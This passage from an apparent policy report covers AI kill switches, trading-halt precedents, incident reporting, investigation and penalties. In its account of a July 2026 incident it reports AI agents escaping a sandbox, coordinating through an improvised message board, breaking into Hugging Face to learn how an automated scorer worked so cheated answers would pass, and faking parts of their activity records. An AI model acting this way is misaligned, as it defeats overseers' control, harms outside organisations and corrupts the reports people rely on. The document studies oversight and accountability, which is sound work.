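California is considering a similar power. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom revived the kill switch idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Lost Coast Outpost (2026) reports in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

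*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. California's condition that the company must first refuse to act partly settles when a shutdown would be justified. But an official who has to wait for a refusal may lose time, so the law should also set a deadline for the company's reply.

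### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how the company's automated order system went wrong on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new code on the system's servers over the previous days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test the old code again. The new software reused a setting that had switched on the old code, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started trading with the old code, which had no instruction to stop.

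The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to see the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails about an error that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came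 from.

Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault.

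Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Rules for automated trading

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), also known as rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, was already in force when Knight's system failed. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests an error. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

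Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that fault but did not check whether other systems could send wrong orders. An AI company could make the same mistake if its review confirmed only that a stop button exists.

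The EU's rule is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one without stopping the rest. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers the function essential, especially when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

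Several other parts of RTS 6 would suit AI agents:

- Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them.
- After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- A firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, have another way to manage its open orders, and test these arrangements every year.
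- When a firm lets clients trade through its connection to an exchange, only the firm may set the limits on their orders.

The kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so it would have prevented Knight's later trades but not reversed the earlier ones.

### Whether trading halts calm markets

Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. After a fall of 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

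Some evidence suggests that trading halts help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in a major futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there soon began to recover. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market, although the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

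Other studies are less favourable. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange with similar periods in which trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and prices were 50% to 115% more volatile. Exchanges often halt a share because of important news, so the effect of the halt is hard to separate from the effect of the news.

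Investors who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the "magnet effect". Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) showed in a mathematical model how a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold. China's experience fits this explanation. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

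The evidence is therefore mixed, and the effect of a halt seems to depend on its design. The Chinese thresholds were close to the market's normal swings at the time and only two percentage points apart.

The magnet effect is not a reason for the invoice firm to avoid halts, since nobody gains by rushing to pay bills before its agent stops. It matters more when a government shuts down a widely used model, because firms that expect the order might push urgent work through their agents with fewer checks. Officials should therefore avoid announcing a shutdown long before it takes effect, unless users need the time to switch safely to something else.

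### Limits, automatic halts and drills for agents

The trading rules suggest three requirements for agents. The first is a hard limit that the agent cannot change. Under RTS 6, the firm that provides access to the exchange sets the limits, and the invoice firm's bank could similarly set limits on the agent's payments.

The second is an automatic halt on unusual activity. The invoice agent normally makes about 21 payments a minute, so the bank could block its account after 60 in any minute and keep it blocked until a named employee had investigated. This would catch an agent that repeatedly paid the same bills at high speed, but it would miss one that misread a currency, because the number of payments would stay normal. The software should also compare the payments leaving the firm with the orders they are meant to settle, a check much like the one the SEC found missing at Knight.

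The third requirement is a regular drill. Without warning the clerks, someone introduces a fault into a copy of the agent connected to a test version of the bank. The firm measures the stopping time, from the first bad payment to the last. If the alert takes 5 seconds, the clerk's decision 2 minutes and the halt 25 seconds, about 52 payments go out. If the only clerk who knows the procedure is at lunch for an hour, the total is over 1,250. The firm should also stop the real agent at a quiet time to check that doing so disables its real credentials.

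### Faster detection, caps and delays

At 21 payments a minute, a delay as long as Knight's would let about 940 payments through. The cost depends on the fault. The firm normally pays €2 million a day, or €200 per invoice. If the agent started paying ten times the correct amount, the firm would overpay by €1,800 per invoice, or €37,500 a minute.

Besides stopping the agent sooner, the firm could limit the damage in two other ways. The bank could cap payments at €300,000 an hour, a fifth above the normal average, and block the account once the agent reached the cap. Or ordinary software could hold every payment for two hours before sending it to the bank, giving the firm time to cancel it. The table shows how much the firm would overpay if it recovered nothing afterwards.

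| Protection | Firm notices after 5 minutes | After 45 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €187,500 | €1.69 million | €6.75 million |
| Cap | €187,500 | Up to €270,000 | Up to €270,000 |
| Two-hour hold | Nothing | Nothing | €2.25 million |
| Both | Nothing | Nothing | Up to €270,000 |

Noticing the fault after 5 minutes instead of 45 saves €1.5 million, but only if the alert detects this kind of fault. The cap saves almost as much, even if nobody is watching. It must keep the account blocked until an employee reopens it, because a cap that reset every hour would allow three times the loss in three hours. Clerks would probably also notice the blocked account long before three hours had passed.

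A cap doesn't help if the agent pays the right amounts to the wrong suppliers, because the total looks normal. In 45 minutes the agent would misdirect about €187,500 without reaching the cap, but the hold would let the firm cancel all of it. Neither measure helps if the firm learns of the mistake only when a supplier complains a month later. It is probably best to spend first on the cap and the hold, since both are simple software, and then on better detection.

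### Making actions reversible

A delay protects the firm only if it can still cancel during that time. In 2012, American share trades took three business days to settle, but they were binding as soon as Knight made them. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved the most, and Knight bore the loss on the others. After the flash crash, by contrast, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their earlier level.

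Under EU payments law, a firm generally can't withdraw a payment order once its bank has received it. But if the order is for a future date, the firm can cancel it until the end of the business day before that date. The invoice agent could therefore date every payment for the next working day, and a clerk could check the day's total before going home. Most suppliers would not notice, because they usually allow weeks for payment. Instant payments, which arrive within ten seconds, should need special permission.

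Other actions can be made reversible too. The accounting system can keep old versions of each record, a deleted file can stay in a recycling folder for 30 days, and the email system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Staff usually have to undo a series of actions in reverse order. If a poisoned attachment led the agent to change a supplier's account number, they should cancel the pending payments, restore the old number, and remove the false information from the agent's memory before restarting it. Otherwise the agent could make the same change again.

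Some harms have no reverse. Nobody can make a competitor forget a confidential contract, so actions like this need approval or proof beforehand.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping the invoice agent for an hour delays about 1,250 payments, which the agent can make later, so the firm can tolerate some false alarms. But if an agent controls a patient's treatment or part of a power grid, stopping it halfway through a task may be more dangerous than letting it continue.

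Suppose an agent adjusts the dose of a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. If the stop function also switched off the pump, the patient's blood pressure could fall dangerously within minutes. A safer design would keep the pump running at the last rate a doctor approved, sound an alarm and hand control to a nurse. Many automated insulin pumps already do something similar, returning to a preset rate when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor.

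A system may also need active support to stay in a safe state. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. But their fuel still gave off heat, and when the tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, three of the cores melted. A stop function for an agent used in infrastructure therefore has to specify what must keep running after the agent stops, and what will power and control it.

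Each important task needs a fallback that works without the agent, such as a simple program, a second model or a trained person. Drills should test the handover to the fallback as well as stopping the agent, because people who have not done a job for a year may no longer do it well, and there may be too few of them. At the invoice firm, a realistic fallback would be for two clerks to pay the 200 or 300 most urgent bills while the rest waited.

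McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt organisations' daily work and that they need a plan for it. A government-ordered shutdown is the hardest case, since one model may serve hospitals, water companies and thousands of offices at once. The law should require officials to use the narrowest stop that would end the danger, and operators of critical services to show in advance that they can manage without the model. Without that preparation, officials may hesitate to shut down a dangerous model because too many people depend on it.

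## Incident reporting and investigation

Stopping an agent protects the firm that runs it, but other firms may be running the same agent with the same fault. Incident reports are meant to warn those firms, and investigations to find the cause. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials decided that the state's reporting law did not cover the incident. Outside researchers investigated it, but only on OpenAI's terms.

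### What a reporting system has to settle

Suppose a malicious attachment makes the invoice agent pay €18,000 to a thief. The table compares California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, with a system that would help other firms avoid the same loss.

| Question | California's law | A system for deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Wrong payments, and near misses that a clerk or the bank caught |
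| Who reports? | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | The firm and the agent's seller |
| To whom? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A body that can warn every firm using the agent |
| How fast? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within hours, if a thief could reuse the attachment |
| With what protection? | Reports are exempt from public records requests | No names published and no penalty for an honest mistake |
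| Who learns from it? | State officials, and the legislature through a yearly anonymised summary | The seller and its other customers |

An incident report in California need only include the date, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state may pass reports on to the federal government. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

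California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law firm O’Melveny summarises the four kinds:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights
- a catastrophe of the kind the law is meant to prevent
- death or injury because a developer has lost control of its model
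- a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The first three require actual harm, so a near miss does not count. The fourth has further conditions, which became important in July. None of the four covers the stolen €18,000.

### Deadlines in three states and the EU

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
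| New York | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | January 2028 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | December 2027 for most systems |
| EU, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The AI Office | August 2025 |

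The reporting duty in Illinois's frontier AI law starts a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and California both set a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a provision that fits the July incident more closely than anything in the state laws.

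When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. California's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72-hour period begins when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Levi and colleagues. A developer that is slow to investigate a warning can therefore delay its deadline, particularly in California.

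Reports written to a short deadline also lack detail, because the people who could explain the problem are still busy containing it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report after the emergency. California allows developers to amend a report but does not require them to.

### Confidential reports of near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

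The FAA set up a programme for reporting near misses the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the person for details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter and add the account to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.

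The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, unless they describe accidents or crimes. If a pilot broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. Pilots with another violation in the previous five years do not qualify for the waiver.

Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how often a mistake happens. A hundred reports of a confusing runway sign are good evidence that the sign confuses people, but the true number of incidents could be 200 or 20,000.

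A similar service for agents could take a report from a clerk who noticed a changed account number just in time, then warn other firms without naming the clerk's employer. NIST might be a suitable host because it mostly writes voluntary guidance. But companies might hesitate to confide in it if its testing centre, CAISI, gained the power to license auditors or block models.

### Independent accident investigation

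The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose own decisions may have contributed to an accident, as they did with the 737 MAX. Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, recordings and documents. Investigators can enter the site, copy records and compel witnesses to testify. The airline and the manufacturer usually supply engineers to help establish the facts, but the board alone determines the probable cause.

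By law, nobody may use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for engineers to help investigators without worrying that the board's conclusions will be used against their employer in court. Courts admit the investigators' factual reports, so victims can use the flight data but need their own experts to argue who was at fault. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

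Aviation keeps near-miss reporting separate from crash investigation because reporting relies on people trusting NASA to protect them, while crash investigators need the power to demand evidence from companies that would prefer to withhold it. If one agency did both jobs, a pilot might reasonably fear that a confidential report would end up in an accident file.

### Under-reporting of faulty medical devices

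Medical device makers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if the problem needs urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days.

Many problems still go unreported. In 1986, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, but a nurse may not report a device's fault because she blames herself, and a hospital may not report it because it worries about being sued.

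Even when incidents are reported, the reports may not help anyone else if the regulator doesn't publish them. For about two decades, the FDA let some medical device makers send summaries of malfunctions that it kept out of its public database. In 2016, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. After the news service KFF Health News revealed the programme's scale, the FDA ended it in 2019 and released the old data.

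Agents' mistakes are probably just as easy to miss. The invoice firm may learn of a wrong payment a month later and assume a clerk mistyped the number. Software could draft a report whenever the firm reverses one of the agent's payments, and a clerk could add an explanation and send it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

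Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI found no effect on customer data. In a separate statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
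| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's staff trace suspicious activity to a hacking test but decide they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; they take it offline, and hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
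| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, using its own AI-assisted monitoring. OpenAI identified the source nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had alerted its users and law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI notified the maker of the software its agents had exploited and began contacting the owners of the other affected services. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

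The warnings in May and June did not reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A similar failure to share information preceded the TWA crash, but this one occurred within a single company.

### Why California's law did not apply

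At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury, so the incident could have qualified only under the category for deceptive models. That category covers only deception that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

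Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the first condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the second condition would be the hardest to satisfy, and they were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Later evidence made deception more plausible, since some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. But the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

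A faster deadline would not have helped under such a narrow definition. If the law had covered any agent that escaped its operator's limits, a 72-hour deadline starting with the alert on 27 June would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. If the countdown had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, Hugging Face would have had no warning under either deadline.

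California's attorney general has announced an investigation. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover break-ins by agents at Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

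OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation in detail. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

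Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. Several subjects were out of scope:

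- the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

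The researchers could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Some records were incomplete, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that agents had faked. All the fakes they found were small trials, but they could not rule out more convincing ones they had missed. They never learned why so many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

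With so much to read, the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The choice of records affected the results. The researchers started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received a much fuller set only on their last visit. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding then "shifted greatly".

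The researchers view their access more favourably. They praise OpenAI for answering questions and providing more data on request, and call the inquiry an excellent precedent. But they also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this concern affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, later wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for such inquiries.

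The inquiry provides fairly strong evidence about what the agents did, because the researchers could compare messages with the records of the agents that sent them. It provides almost no evidence about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the early warnings. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of that decision, which the company prepared with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

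### An investigator with legal powers

METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to have permission to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Arnold and Llerena want the authorities to have investigative powers, so that access does not depend on a company's goodwill. An agency modelled on the NTSB could combine these ideas. It would choose its own questions and investigators, demand evidence and publish its findings without the company's approval.

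Such an agency would need a rule requiring developers to preserve evidence. OpenAI's transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. Developers should keep tamper-resistant logs and stop deleting records as soon as they suspect an incident. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the main model, but the law should require developers to keep a sealed copy that investigators can run safely.

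The agency would also need technical staff and a lot of computing power. Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300. Investigators will therefore have to use AI, preferably from a different developer. They should arrange access in advance, because when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests and the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

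A severity threshold for full investigations would keep minor cases from overwhelming the agency. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and a short notice would be enough for most of these. A full investigation could be compulsory when an agent breaks into an outside organisation, causes serious harm, or stays out of its operator's control for more than a day. The July incident would have qualified on the first ground alone. Notices should be required even when no harm occurs, so that the agency learns of near misses.

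The NTSB's conclusions cannot be used in damages lawsuits. A similar rule for AI incidents could encourage engineers to speak openly, but nearly all the evidence about an incident is inside the developer's systems. Victims should therefore be able to use the factual record, as they can after an air crash.

A reporting duty could lead companies to look less hard for problems. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Strict confidentiality would also keep trade secrets and unfixed security flaws from becoming public, though the agency would still need to be able to warn anyone at risk.

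Speed is another difficulty. A major NTSB investigation often takes one to two years, and if an AI investigation took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before it ended. METR and Redwood published their report four weeks after agreeing on its scope, so an AI investigator could reasonably aim to publish the basic facts within a month and the causes later.

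Unlike an air crash, an attack by AI agents can go unnoticed by the agents' developer. OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had attacked anyone. The investigator should therefore be able to open a case when a victim reports an attack, and to ask every developer whose models might be responsible to search its logs. Hugging Face could have asked developers to do this on 16 July, but they would have had no obligation to comply.

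## Penalties, liability, insurance and voluntary pledges

Safeguards, including an investigator's requests, have little effect unless the company has a reason to comply. Fines under the three US state laws are too small to give a large developer much reason, but EU fines can exceed $100 million. The White House accord of September 2026, the main national agreement in the United States, has no penalties. For an ordinary business that uses an agent, contracts and insurance will often matter more than these laws or the accord.

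### Maximum fines

In all three states, the attorney general has to sue a developer to obtain a fine. The table compares the maximum state fines that KPMG lists with two levels of revenue. The first, $500 million, is the threshold for a large frontier developer. The second, $4.6 billion, is Anthropic's 2025 revenue according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, which cites a leaked prospectus.

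| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $4.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.02%, then 0.07% |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models and most duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |
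| EU, prohibited practices | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | At least 7% | 7% |

A company earning $4.6 billion a year takes less than two hours to earn $1 million and about 11 days to earn $138 million, the amount of the EU's 3% penalty.

For AI systems, the EU caps a small or medium-sized company's fine at the lower of the two figures. If the invoice agent's seller had revenue of €20 million and broke the high-risk rules with a version that grants credit, it could be fined at most €600,000.

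### Expected penalties

A company deciding whether to break a rule also has to consider whether anyone will find out, because its expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection and punishment.

Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping some safety tests it promised in its framework. If it has a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000, and skipping the tests is profitable. To remove the profit, the fine would have to be at least $50 million ($5 million divided by 0.1). If audits raised the chance of being caught and fined to 50%, a $10 million fine would be enough. With the EU's maximum fine of $138 million, a 4% chance would make the tests worth running.

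The result also depends on how courts count violations. If a judge treated 200 skipped tests as 200 violations, California's maximum penalty would be $200 million instead of $1 million.

The calculation leaves out some things companies care about, including publicity and investors' trust. Knight Capital's trading losses, for example, hurt it far more than its fine did. But a developer doesn't automatically bear the loss when its agents harm someone else, so the law has to make it pay.

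### Court orders and market access

A court can order a company to stop a practice or carry out a promised test. If the company disobeys, the court can impose fines that grow every day until it complies. This works better than a single fine when the violation is ongoing.

Exclusion from a market can cost far more than a fine. If the invoice agent's seller earned €7 million a year in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it more than 11 times the maximum fine of €600,000. Illinois uses a mild form of this penalty. According to KPMG, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

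American developers don't need a licence to train or sell a model, so regulators can't punish them by revoking one, and the existing state laws rely on lawsuits instead.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can act against AI companies without a new AI law because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that lasts 20 years and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating an FTC privacy order from 2012. The FTC can also restrict the technology. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with photos from users the company had deceived.

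On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as reported in Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

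The inquiry could help enforce disclosure. If the invoice agent's seller advertised an error rate of one in 10,000 and knew the true figure was one in 100, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The agency would have a harder case against a seller that made no claims about safety.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's AI task force. He is therefore negotiating voluntary commitments with companies that his own agency is investigating. The dual role gives him leverage over them but could also make the FTC reluctant to embarrass an administration that has praised the companies for policing themselves.

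### Liability for harm

If an agent harms someone, the victim may be able to sue the agent's developer or deployer. Unlike a fixed fine, compensation grows with the damage. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

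A class action against OpenAI will test liability for a much more autonomous system. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the suit alleges that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A Californian law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which suggests that developers take the risk seriously.

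In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injuries, private property and lost data. It does not cover a business's financial losses, so the invoice firm would have to rely on its contract with the seller.

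Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to a year's fees. A customer that pays €60,000 a year and loses €1.69 million because of a fault, as in the example of a 45-minute delay, would recover less than 4% of its loss. Customers with enough bargaining power should ask for a higher limit, at least for faults in safeguards that the seller has promised.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against catastrophes. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so it has less reason to prevent harm beyond the first $50 million. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, as it does for drivers.

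### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces the liability of companies that meet a stated condition, such as passing an independent assessment. The nonprofit Fathom promoted this idea in California and planned to take it to other states, according to Axios' *Independent AI safety panels*. Companies that volunteered for certification against a higher standard of care than the industry norm would receive some legal protection. Supporters argue that this would attract companies that are not legally required to undergo an audit.

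Critics object that the protection would still apply if the assessor had missed a serious fault. The victim would then bear the loss, and the company would have little reason to look for dangers outside the assessment.

The force of each argument depends on how strong the protection is. Suppose the invoice agent's seller has a 2% chance each year of having to pay a €5 million claim, which is an expected cost of €100,000 a year, and that an assessment costs €40,000 a year.

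| Effect of passing | Expected liability saved | Does the seller volunteer? | Expected liability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court may consider the result | Perhaps €10,000 | No | €100,000, since it skips the assessment |
| The victim must meet a higher standard of proof | Perhaps €50,000 | Yes | €50,000 |
| Full immunity | €100,000 | Yes | Nothing |

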